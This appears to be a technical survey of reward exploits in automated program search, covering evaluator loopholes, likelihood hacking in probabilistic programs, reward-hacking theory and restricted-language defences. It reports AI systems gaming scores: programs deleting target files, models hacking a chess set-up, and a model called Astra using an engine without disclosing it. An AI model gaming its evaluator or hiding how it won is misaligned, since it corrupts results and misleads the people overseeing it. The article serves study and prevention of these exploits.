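# Preventing Reward Exploits by Design or Auditing for Them Afterwards in Automated Program Search

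## What is an exploit in automated program search, and where can it be stopped?

In automated program search, a computer generates candidate programs, runs them, scores each one numerically, and uses the scores to decide which programs to keep or what to generate next. Older systems altered code at random, imitating biological mutation, while most current ones ask a large language model (LLM) to write the changes. Researchers use these methods to find mathematical constructions, repair faulty software, speed up code for graphics processors and build statistical models.

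The score is a proxy for what the designer wants, and the two can differ. An exploit is a program, or a feature of one, that raises the score without doing the intended task. Designers have two broad defences. Prevention by design means choosing the score, the programming language or the scoring code so that a class of exploits cannot occur or cannot raise the score. Auditing means letting the search run and looking for exploits among the programs it produces.

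### The search loop

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, makes a good running picture because it separates its parts cleanly. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the user supplies an evaluator, which is a function that takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers for the search to maximise. The user also supplies a starting program, with comment markers around the code that the system may rewrite. That region is the evolve block. The starting code can be as crude as a one-line function that returns a constant. The system then repeats five steps:

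1. Generate: an LLM receives an earlier program, some others for inspiration and their scores, and proposes an edit.
2. Run: the system applies the edit and executes the new program.
3. Score: the evaluator returns its numbers.
4. Select: the program and its score go into a database, from which the system draws promising programs as parents.
5. Repeat.

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, gives a small example: place N equal circles in a unit square so that their common radius is as large as possible. The evolve block holds a function that proposes centres c₁, …, c_N, with cᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ). The evaluator computes the largest radius those centres allow:

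r = min( minᵢ {xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ, yᵢ, 1 − yᵢ}, ½ minᵢ<ⱼ ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖ )

The score is the smaller of two terms. The first is the shortest distance from any centre to a wall, and the second is half the distance between the two closest centres. Bérczi's evaluator also rejects malformed outputs, and this check matters a good deal. Nine circles cannot have a radius above 1/6, but if the evaluator doesn't check the count, a program can score about 0.29 by returning only two centres, placed towards opposite corners.

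Other systems use reinforcement learning, in which the scores adjust the language model itself, making it more likely to write programs like those that scored well. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary frameworks and found that all four follow the same cycle of proposal, evaluation and feedback but differ in how they select parents and keep their programs diverse.

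Bérczi calls the fixed part of such a system "immutable mathematics". The evolve block contains the search strategy and can be changed, but changing the evaluator would change what the experiment means. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* likewise describes the block as mutable and the code around it as immutable. But software has to enforce that boundary. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search run with OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, which did not enforce the block's markers when it applied edits. The task was to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget. The evaluator did not check the length of the returned list against the budget, and the search found a program that did nothing useful. Adding one assertion fixed this. The same weakness had also inflated the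 best score of another run, at iteration 1264, so the investigators discarded that program and reported the one from iteration 1073.

### Why selection by score finds exploits

An exploit can arise without any part of this loop intending it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from decades of evolutionary computing, most of them from systems with no language model. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on average ground speed over ten seconds, hoping they would evolve to walk. Instead, the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, which covered ground quickly, but only once. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often simpler than achieving the intended goal, so blind variation tends to reach the loophole first.

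In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for the designer's true objective, r̃ for the score, and Δ = r* − r̃ for the gap between them. Since r̃ = r* − Δ, a candidate program can reach the top by being good (high r*) or because the score greatly overstates its quality (Δ far below zero). A selection procedure that compares only r̃ cannot distinguish the two cases.

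Automated search tests so many candidates that even rare exploits are likely to appear. Bérczi's runs typically produced more than 5,000 candidates each. If one candidate in a thousand contained an exploit, a run of that size would score about five of them, and a single one with a high enough score would become a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread its strategy through the whole population. The search then optimises for an evaluator bug that would do no harm among ten honest programmers. Capable models increase the risk, since an agent that can read or edit the evaluator no longer has to find an exploit by chance.

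### Where the fault lies

How to fix an exploit depends on whether the fault is in the meaning of the program, in the evaluator and its surroundings, or in the specification, which is the precise statement of what a correct program must do.

An exploit can lie in what a program means, even when the evaluator runs it correctly. A probabilistic program describes how some data could have arisen, and its score is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Popular languages for these programs also let the author add an arbitrary term to the score. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, trained a language model to write such programs and found some with a bonus term labelled "regularisation", the name of a respectable statistical technique. The term raised the score without describing the data any better. They call this likelihood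 hacking, in which a program's probabilities over all possible data no longer add up to one.

Faults in the evaluator and its surroundings are more familiar to programmers. GenProg, an early system for repairing software by evolution, once scored candidates by comparing their output with target files on disk. Lehman and colleagues report that one candidate deleted the files, after which the comparison gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers. Evaluators can also have mathematical faults. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their evaluators had to confirm a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, but checked only a discrete approximation, so a function could pass the check while violating the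 condition. Code for graphics processors is usually scored by running time, so errors in timing can also be exploited.

Even a flawless evaluator can still reward a bad program if the specification is wrong. In another GenProg experiment, the tests for a sorting program checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. Lehman and colleagues also describe an optical design that met every formal requirement and beat the best known solutions by a factor of two, but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick, which nobody had thought to forbid.

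The borders between these categories are not always sharp. When one project capped the processor time a repaired program could use, GenProg evolved programs that slept forever and so used none. The fault could lie in the meter, which missed the delay, or in the specification, which should have limited elapsed time instead of processor time. Wang and colleagues sort exploits by whether a model games surface features, reasoning shortcuts, the judge or the environment, which suits a general survey of language models. For a designer of program search, it is more useful to sort exploits by where the repair is needed, because guarding the target files, for example, would not have prevented the empty-list exploit.

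### Where a defence can act

The earliest point at which an exploit can be stopped is before any program is written. If the language has no construct for adding arbitrary score terms, a program cannot include the "regularisation" bonus. Designers can also restrict what the evolve block can read. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) searched for a function whose value falls as a geometric procedure simplifies a shape. In the first few runs, some candidates exploited signals that only tracked time, such as the number of pieces the procedure had created so far. A function built on such a count can fall as the procedure runs, regardless of the geometry. To prevent this, Bérczi passed the function only a fixed set of features and required identical inputs to give identical outputs.

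A designer can place a gate, a check that rejects or penalises a candidate before selection, between writing and scoring. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a gate used while training models that do machine-learning engineering. On hard tasks, the models would shuffle the sample answer file and submit it. The remedy was an LLM judge that read the code before it ran. Flagged code was not run and received a reward of −0.5.

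The scoring step can also neutralise an exploit that the language permits. In *Progress over Points* (2025), programs compete to train a small language model quickly and may alter any of the code. At run time the evaluator restores its own data selection, sequence length and loss function (the formula that measures prediction error), so a program that redefines its error as zero gains nothing.

A check after scoring can keep an exploit from being used to generate new programs. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, sends each program that passes evaluation to a separate agent, which reads the code and removes suspected exploits from the pool of parents. Investigators can also look for exploits in the finished results. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating in programming tasks, combines tests the model never saw, LLM judges,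 detection of edits to the test files, and human review.

### What acceptance proves

A check counts as prevention if passing it proves that the program has some property, and as auditing if passing means only that the check found nothing wrong. Timing alone does not separate the two, because a type checker (the part of a compiler that rejects ill-formed code) and an LLM judge both inspect a finished program and can run at the same point in the search loop.

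Karwowski and colleagues use both sorts of check for the same property. Their numerical test used data consisting of three yes-or-no values, so there were eight possible data sets. For each data set y, they estimated the probability Z(y) that a program assigned to it, then added the eight estimates to get a total M, which is one for an honest program. They flagged any program with |log M| above 0.05. This tolerance absorbs estimation error, but it also lets a program whose probabilities total 1.05 pass. Their type checker, for a small restricted language, comes with a theorem that every program it accepts has a total of exactly one for every setting of its parameters.

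A check is sound for a property if every program it accepts has that property. Any check, sound or not, can meet four situations:

| | Honest program | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| Check rejects | False rejection | Correct rejection |

A fallible detector can miss exploits or flag legitimate programs, and tuning it to reduce one error usually increases the other. If Karwowski and colleagues tightened their tolerance, estimation noise would cause some legitimate programs to be flagged, while a looser tolerance would let larger exploits through. In Bérczi's test for identical outputs, one mismatch proves that a function depends on something it should not, but any number of matches shows only that the inputs tried so far did not expose a dependence.

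A sound check never accepts a program that violates the property being checked, but it may reject programs that satisfy it. Even a check that rejects every program is sound. In practice, sound checks can be quite restrictive. Karwowski and colleagues had an LLM try to translate 1,163 published models in Stan, a widely used statistical language, into a restricted version. It could carry over 721 of them (62%) unchanged or with mechanical edits. The other 442 needed more work, often because they used constructs that statisticians regard as ordinary.

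A sound check guarantees only the property it checks, so it can still accept a bad program if that property is poorly chosen. For example, a valid proof that a program's output is always sorted would accept GenProg's empty list, because an empty list counts as sorted.

### When the intended task is itself in dispute

Both that choice and the meaning of "exploit" depend on what the designer intended. *EvilGenie* defines reward hacking as optimising a reward at the expense of the designer's intent, but that intent is not always written down. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored competitive-programming solutions on the private tests that decide the real contest. Two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of the problems for which they had scores. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests. Few people would call that cheating,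 yet the program raised its score without getting better at the task.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to win against a chess engine and found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 often hacked the set-up without being told to. Critics questioned whether "hacking" was a fair name when the instruction was simply to win.

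In November 2026, *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) tested how the wording of a prompt affected whether OpenAI's model Astra used a chess engine. The prompt told Astra that the test measured "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Astra used an engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final answer. Hoang then defined the phrase "your own ability" as the capacity to do the task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. With that definition, Astra played five games without an engine and lost them all. After trying 41 configurations, Hoang found that replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" was enough by itself to cut engine use to one game in ten, although no version of the prompt prohibited the engine.

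Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one, and that the original result is weaker evidence of knowing violation than it first appeared. The samples are small, but a fall from 20 out of 20 to 1 out of 10 is hard to attribute to chance. A commenter, Brendan Long, replied that an experimenter can try every phrasing to find one that works, whereas someone relying on the system needs to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. They can both be right, because Hoang's result concerns how the model interpreted the task, while Long is asking whether people can safely rely on that interpretation.

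The scoring rule stayed the same throughout Hoang's experiment, with one point for a win and zero for anything else. The better wording changed what the model attempted, but a program search that kept whatever won would still favour the games with the engine.

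## Can a reward function be written so that it has no exploits?

A designer can try to write a reward function under which no program scores higher by serving the designer worse, rather than reword the prompt as Hoang did. Theorists, working mostly in reinforcement learning, have found that how well this can work depends on which behaviours the search can choose from as well as on how carefully the designer writes the reward.

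### When a score and the true reward disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. In program search, the policy can be a candidate program or the language model that writes the candidates. Let J_true(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the designer's true reward, and J_proxy(π) the average it earns under the score. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

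J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

The score and the true reward are unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises the score while lowering the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1, and cleaning either of the other rooms gains at least that much. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much. Counting all three rooms equally can also fail. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, the score ranks the attic and bedroom (2 points) above the kitchen (1 point),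 although the kitchen is worth more to the owner (3 against 2.5).

This definition is narrower than the everyday idea of an exploit because it requires the true reward to fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes an automatic prompt revision that adopted vocabulary an LLM judge scored highly. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision at identifying defects stayed the same. An unhackable score could still reward this kind of padding, because precision did not fall.

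### Why chance makes the condition so strict

The score that counts the attic and bedroom is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Suppose the robot tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads, and cleans nothing on tails. Its average score and its average value to the owner are both 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the score but lowers the value, so the score is now hackable even though neither reward has changed.

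Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may use chance), two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so gives every policy the same score, or if both rank every policy in the same order. A useful score therefore cannot be simpler than the true reward and still be unhackable.

A score never reverses the true reward's ranking of programs and lotteries over them only if it is the same as the true reward apart from its zero point and unit. Suppose the two agree on the best and worst programs. By the true reward, a program in between might be worth as much as a lottery that picks the best program with probability 0.6 and the worst one otherwise. By the score, it might be worth as much as a lottery with probability 0.4. The true reward then ranks the program above a lottery with probability 0.5, and the score ranks it below. To rule out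 every such reversal, the two probabilities must match for every program, and these probabilities determine the score and the true reward up to a zero point and a unit.

Policies that act over many steps need a longer argument, because randomising each action differs from tossing one coin at the start. In a corridor, an agent that picks left or right afresh at every step wanders back and forth, while one that chooses a direction once walks to one end. The proof instead uses visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Average reward is a weighted sum of these counts. If the policy can vary slightly in every direction, so can its visit counts, and two weighted sums that never disagree under such variations must rank the policies identically.

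The theorem still applies when only policies within a fixed margin of the best are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets leave room for small variations in every direction.

Skalse and colleagues note, however, that a hackable score does not always lead to hacking. In the coin-toss example, a robot that fully maximised its score would clean the attic and the bedroom every time, which is worth at least 2 to the owner. A successful search would therefore find a harmless behaviour, even though the reversal exists.

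### What a finite set of policies allows

Skalse and colleagues found that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable score that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually turns the true reward towards its opposite and stops at the first tie between policies, which must occur before any two swap places. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two policies are enough to show why the condition is needed, since any score that separates them ranks them either correctly or in reverse.

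This result is encouraging but modest, because the score it provides may differ from the true reward by only a single tie, and constructing it this way requires already knowing the true reward. Programs up to a given length form a finite set, so some imperfect but safe score may well exist for them. However, the theorem gives a designer no reason to think that the score already in use is safe.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, designers must limit the set of possible policies or control the optimisation. A guarantee therefore usually requires restricting the search as well as improving the reward. The restriction can be severe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a repaired reward unhackable relative to a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal for the repaired reward. In program search, restricting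 the language can be more useful because it can make a whole class of exploits impossible to write.

### Limiting how far the search moves

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the 2022 definition too strict for practical use. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before further training. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and they define hacking as occurring when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

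In their traffic simulation, average speed correlated with short journeys as long as cars drove in a human-like way. A policy trained only on average speed learned to block motorway on-ramps, which kept the main road fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. When training also penalised departures from the base policy's pattern of states and actions, the true reward rose to −1,150.

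Their theorem gives a lower bound on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, r is the correlation between the two rewards, and χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the base policy.

The bound weakens quickly as a search compares more candidates. Suppose r is 0.9 and the search draws n independent programs from a language model and keeps the highest scorer. If no scores tie, χ² equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or roughly n/2. With ten programs and bell-shaped scores, the winner averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the subtracted term is 0.90, and the bound guarantees a true gain of about 0.7. With 5,000 programs, about as many as one of Bérczi's runs produced, the winner averages about 3.7 but the subtracted term is about 21.8. The winner may still be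 excellent, but the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. Staying close to familiar programs also conflicts with the purpose of many of these searches, which is to find something new.

Distance from the starting point isn't a complete measure of danger either. Wahi points out that a small change can concentrate probability on a nearby exploit, and a large change may lead to places where the evaluator is accurate.

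Other methods assume a bound on the score's error and use it to limit the optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the score and the true reward as directions and uses the largest possible angle between them to work out when it is safe to stop, though stopping there may also give up some true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against every proxy that correlates sufficiently with the true reward, instead of relying on one. Both approaches need the designer to know roughly how wrong the score can be, which is hard to estimate before anyone has found an exploit.

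A correct reward can also mislead if the evaluator runs candidates in an inaccurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a matching impossibility result for simulators, and finds that the reassuring result for finite sets does not carry over to them. It offers a weaker guarantee for designers who can tolerate small reversals. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ, and a reversal matters only if both the simulator and reality rank the two policies in opposite orders by more than ε. No such reversal can occur if the planning horizon (roughly, how many future steps count) is at most

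H = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate increases H to only 101 steps.

Some recent work is more pessimistic. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that hacking is inevitable whenever the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can prevent the catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

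These arguments apply best to objectives too complex to write down, but some program searches have simpler ones. In circle packing, the score and the true reward are the same as long as the evaluator computes the radius correctly, so the 2022 theorem poses no obstacle.

### A progress bonus that does not pay for going in circles

Even when the objective is sound, designers often add a bonus for partial progress, because a reward given only at the end gives a search little guidance. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) that the cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

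Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the following bonus for moving from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward.

In a simple example, three states form a loop, A → B → C → A, and C also has an exit to a goal where the run ends. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A naive designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal and nothing for the step from C back to A. One lap from A then earns 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 in discounted bonuses, which is more than the penalties for its steps.

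Now set Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(C) = 6, with zero at the goal. The three bonuses around the loop are:

- A to B: 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7
- B to C: 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4
- C to A: 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6

Discounted to the start of the lap, they total 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0. Counting the original rewards as well, the two strategies earn:

| Strategy from A | No bonus | Naive bonus | Potential-based bonus |
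|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 2.15 | 10.28 | 2.15 |
| Circle forever | −10.00 | 11.03 | −10.00 |

The naive bonus makes circling the better strategy, but the potential-based bonus does not, because each potential the agent gains on entering a state cancels when it leaves. Over a whole run, only −Φ(start) remains, whatever route the agent takes. The bonus therefore lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

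The theorem assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, that the potential depends only on the state, and that the bonus uses the same γ as the total reward. Without discounting (γ = 1), every policy must also be certain to reach an end state eventually. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack the theorem's guarantee.

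An agent that edits a program over several turns can face the same problem as the cyclist. If it earns a point whenever a test starts to pass but loses nothing when a test breaks, it can gain points by breaking and repairing the same code. Rewarding the change in the number of passing tests removes that gain. But the theorem guarantees only that a potential-based bonus leaves the best policies under the original reward unchanged, including any that are exploits. If deleting the target files earns a perfect score, as it did for GenProg, it will still earn one after the designer adds the bonus.

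### Weighted sums, penalties and hard constraints

Many program searches score only the finished program, so they have no intermediate steps to reward. Their designers more often have to combine several measurements into one score. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that with a weighted sum such as w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃, the search may improve only S₂ if that term is easy to raise. The guide recommends lowering w₂ and says that calibration may take two or three trial runs.

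Lowering the weight on a measurement prevents exploits only if the measurement has an upper limit. Suppose a score is 0.7 times the fraction of tests passed plus 0.3 times the speed-up. A correct program that runs twice as fast scores 1.3, while an empty program that passes no tests but runs 50 times as fast scores 15. Cutting the speed weight to 0.01 puts the correct program ahead, 0.72 to 0.50, but an empty program that runs 100 times as fast would score 1.0 and rank first again. Counting speed only for programs that pass every test prevents a program from making up for failed tests with speed.

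In reinforcement learning, a reward component's influence can also depend on how much its scores vary. Some training methods add up the components and then compare each output's total with those of other outputs in its group. *Decomposer* (2026), a study of turning symbolic music into programs, explains that the most variable components can then dominate, even when the designer gave the others substantial weight. *GDPO* (2026) puts each component on a common scale within the group before adding them. This brings the weights closer to their intended effect, but it doesn't make an exploitable component any harder to exploit.

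Penalties can go wrong in a similar way. In a score of the form Score − w × Penalty, Google Cloud warns, the search may find that it pays to ignore the constraint. Take the problem of packing nine circles, but let the program choose the radius as well as the centres. With the centres on a three-by-three grid, the largest legal radius is 1/6, or about 0.167. If the program exceeds it by v and the penalty is v, the score is

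1/6 + v − wv = 1/6 + (1 − w)v

With w = 0.5, exceeding the limit by 0.1 raises the score to 0.217. With w = 2, the same violation lowers the score to 0.067. Any weight above 1 is enough to make violations lower the score here, but the designer can work that out only because each unit of violation adds exactly one unit of radius. In most tasks, nobody knows the most that a violation could add to the score.

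Squaring the penalty makes it light for small errors and heavy for large ones, but a small enough violation then raises the score at any finite weight. The score becomes 1/6 + v − wv², which is highest at v = 1/(2w), where the program gains 1/(4w) by cheating. With w = 10, the best violation is 0.05 and the score is 0.192. With w = 1,000, the gain shrinks to 0.00025, but a search for record-breaking constructions may reward even a gain that small.

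Google Cloud advises raising the penalty weight substantially. If the problem persists, it advises adding to the problem description that solutions violating the constraint are "invalid regardless of score". Like Hoang's clearer prompt, this wording does not change the score, so a program that violates the constraint will keep its high score unless the evaluator also rejects it.

With a hard constraint, the evaluator rejects any layout that breaks the rule, so no gain elsewhere can make up for a violation. But it rejects near misses and complete nonsense alike, which gives a search no direction if its early candidates all break the rule. A designer can restore some guidance by scoring each legal layout by its radius and each illegal one as −v, where v is the size of the violation. Every legal layout then beats every illegal one, and smaller violations still rank above larger ones. However,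 rounding errors often force the evaluator to allow a small tolerance, and a search can use all of it.

Bérczi's evaluator calculates the radius itself, so a program cannot propose overlapping circles, and the evaluator does not have to penalize or reject them.

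## How can a restricted language make a class of exploits impossible?

A restricted programming language rules out exploits much as Bérczi's evaluator rules out overlapping circles, but it does so for the whole program. The designer removes the constructs an exploit needs, then proves that no combination of the remaining ones can reproduce it. Karwowski and colleagues did this for likelihood hacking in statistical programs.

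### How a program assigns a probability to data

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program with a few extra instructions. `sample` draws a value at random from a distribution. `observe` multiplies the weight of the current run by the probability that a given distribution assigns to a piece of data. `score` multiplies the weight by any positive number the programmer chooses. Software usually stores the natural logarithm of the weight, measured in nats, so multiplying becomes adding.

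The following program describes three flips of a coin whose bias p is unknown:

```
p ← sample(uniform(0, 1))
observe(y1, bernoulli(p))
observe(y2, bernoulli(p))
observe(y3, bernoulli(p))
return p
```

Here bernoulli(p) is a single flip that comes up heads with probability p. Suppose the data are heads, heads, tails. A run that draws p = 0.5 ends with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and a run that draws p = 0.9 ends with 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The average weight over every p the program might draw is the marginal likelihood, written Z(y). It is the probability that the program as a whole assigns to the data y. For data with k heads,

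Z(y) = ∫₀¹ pᵏ(1 − p)³⁻ᵏ dp = k!(3 − k)!/4!

All heads and all tails each have probability 1/4, and the six mixed outcomes each have probability 1/12. The eight probabilities add up to 2 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/12 = 1.

Statisticians use Z to compare models. A program that assumes a fair coin gives every outcome a probability of 1/8. Three heads are twice as likely under the program above, which treats the bias as unknown, while a mixed outcome is 1.5 times as likely under the fair coin. An automated search for statistical models can therefore use log Z(y) as its score. The program above scores −1.39 on three heads and −2.48 on a mixed outcome. No probability exceeds one, so a program for coin flips can never score above zero if its Z(y) is a true probability.

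Most people who write these programs instead want the probable values of p given the data, which the software finds by dividing each run's weight by Z(y). *Rethinking Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which `sample` and `observe` act roughly as the prior and the likelihood, and Z is the total by which the software divides. A constant that multiplies every weight cancels in this division. *Semantics for probabilistic programming* (2016) accordingly requires only that the average weight be neither zero nor infinite. It also treats an observation as a kind of scoring, since seeing heads from a coin of bias x multiplies the weight by x.

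This explains why popular languages let the author add arbitrary terms. PyMC has `Potential`, Stan has `target +=` and Pyro has `factor`, and modellers use them to encode expert knowledge or distributions that the language lacks. If a modeller's extra term multiplies every weight by 10,000, the conclusions about the coin stay the same, because dividing by Z cancels the factor. Stan drops additive constants from the logarithm by default. But a search that uses Z as the reward doesn't divide by it, so the extra term inflates the score.

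### When the probabilities do not add up to one

Karwowski and colleagues define a program as likelihood hacking if, for at least one setting of its input parameters,

∫ Z(y) dy ≠ 1

The integral, M, runs over every data set the program could have received. For coin flips, it is a sum over the eight outcomes. One bad setting is enough to allow an exploit, because a search can steer towards it. A program counts as a hack if its probabilities could not have come from any joint distribution over data and results, whatever its score. The observed data have no special role in this definition.

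The simplest example from their training runs added a term of 9.21 nats for all data and all parameters. Since e^9.21 is about 10,000, adding it to the coin program raises Z for a mixed outcome from 1/12 to about 830, the score on that outcome from −2.48 to 6.73, and M from 1 to about 10,000. Held-out data do not prevent this, because the bonus is the same on data the program's author has never seen. In the formal set-up, the author does not see the test data and a trusted evaluator computes the score, but the evaluator still has to run the untrusted program.

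A bonus can also depend on the values the program draws. If it does not depend on the data, M is the average of e^bonus over those values. One of the paper's illustrations fits a line whose slope β is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and adds the term log(1 + exp(−10(|β| − 5))). The term is about 50 nats at a slope of zero and nearly zero for slopes well above five. Most draws of β fall close to zero, so M is about 4 × 10²⁰, even though the term looks like a mild preference for slopes below five.

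Some hacks don't need a free score term. For example, a language may let a programmer add two distributions. A mixture weights them, say by half each, so the total stays at one, but adding them without weights gives a total of two. If the two distributions are equal, this doubles Z and raises the score by 0.69 nats per data point, and the program can add any number of further copies.

Observing the same data point twice has a less predictable effect. For continuous data, Z is a density, or probability per unit of measurement, which can exceed one if the distribution is narrow. An honest program can then have a positive log score, so the zero ceiling for coin flips no longer helps anyone to spot a hack. Suppose a program observes y from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and then observes it again from the same distribution. The total is

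M = ∫ N(y; μ, σ)² dy = 1/(2σ√π)

With σ = 0.1, M is 2.82. A data point at the mean has density 3.99, and counting it twice gives 15.9, which raises the log score from 1.38 to 2.77. With σ = 1, M is 0.28, and counting the same point twice lowers the log score from −0.92 to −1.84. The program with σ = 1 therefore meets the definition of likelihood hacking even though the double counting lowers its score. M also depends on the units of the data. If σ = 0.1 is in metres, switching the data to millimetres makes σ 100 and lowers M to 0.0028.

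The definition is therefore wider than the everyday idea of an exploit, as Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge. It covers every program whose probabilities add up to the wrong total, whether or not the error raises the reward. That makes sense for a preventive rule, since the search will find the errors that do.

A program can also read the data before predicting them. If each flip is 1 for heads or 0 for tails, `observe(y1, bernoulli(y1))` assigns probability 1 to whatever the flip was. Doing this for all three flips gives Z = 1 for each of the eight outcomes, so M is 8. The log score is zero, the highest an honest program could get, so an alarm for positive scores would not go off. A program that never observes the data gets the same result, because its weight stays at one. One program in the training runs did something similar to reading the data first, calculating the coin's bias from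 the flips it was supposed to predict.

Predicting two data points from each other can cause the same trouble. Let x and y be yes-or-no values. A valid program might give x even odds and predict that y matches it with probability 0.9. The four outcomes then have probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. If the program instead predicts x from y and y from x, each with probability 0.9 of a match, multiplying the two predictions gives 0.81 for each matching pair and 0.01 for each of the others, a total of 1.64 instead of 1. Statisticians sometimes use such products, called pseudo-likelihoods, to estimate parameters when the true likelihood is hard to compute. That use is legitimate, but a pseudo-likelihood cannot serve as the probability of the data.

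### The three restrictions and how a type checker applies them

Karwowski and colleagues start from a small general language that permits all these programs and impose three restrictions on it:

1. The program must use each data point exactly once, as the thing observed in an `observe` statement. After that, the value becomes an ordinary variable that the program may use freely.
2. The program may not use `score`.
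3. The program may not add distributions together without weights.

A type checker enforces the restrictions by reading the program's text. It keeps two lists. One list, Γ, contains ordinary variables, which the program can use as often as it likes. The other, Δ, contains data points that the program has yet to observe, and the program uses each of these up like a ticket. The rules for the main constructs are:

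| Construct | Data it uses up | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| return(t) | None | t mentions only variables in Γ |
| sample(D) | None | D mentions only variables in Γ |
| observe(x, D) | x | D mentions only variables in Γ |
| p₁, then p₂ | Δ₁ and Δ₂ | p₁ uses up Δ₁, p₂ uses up Δ₂, and they share no data point |
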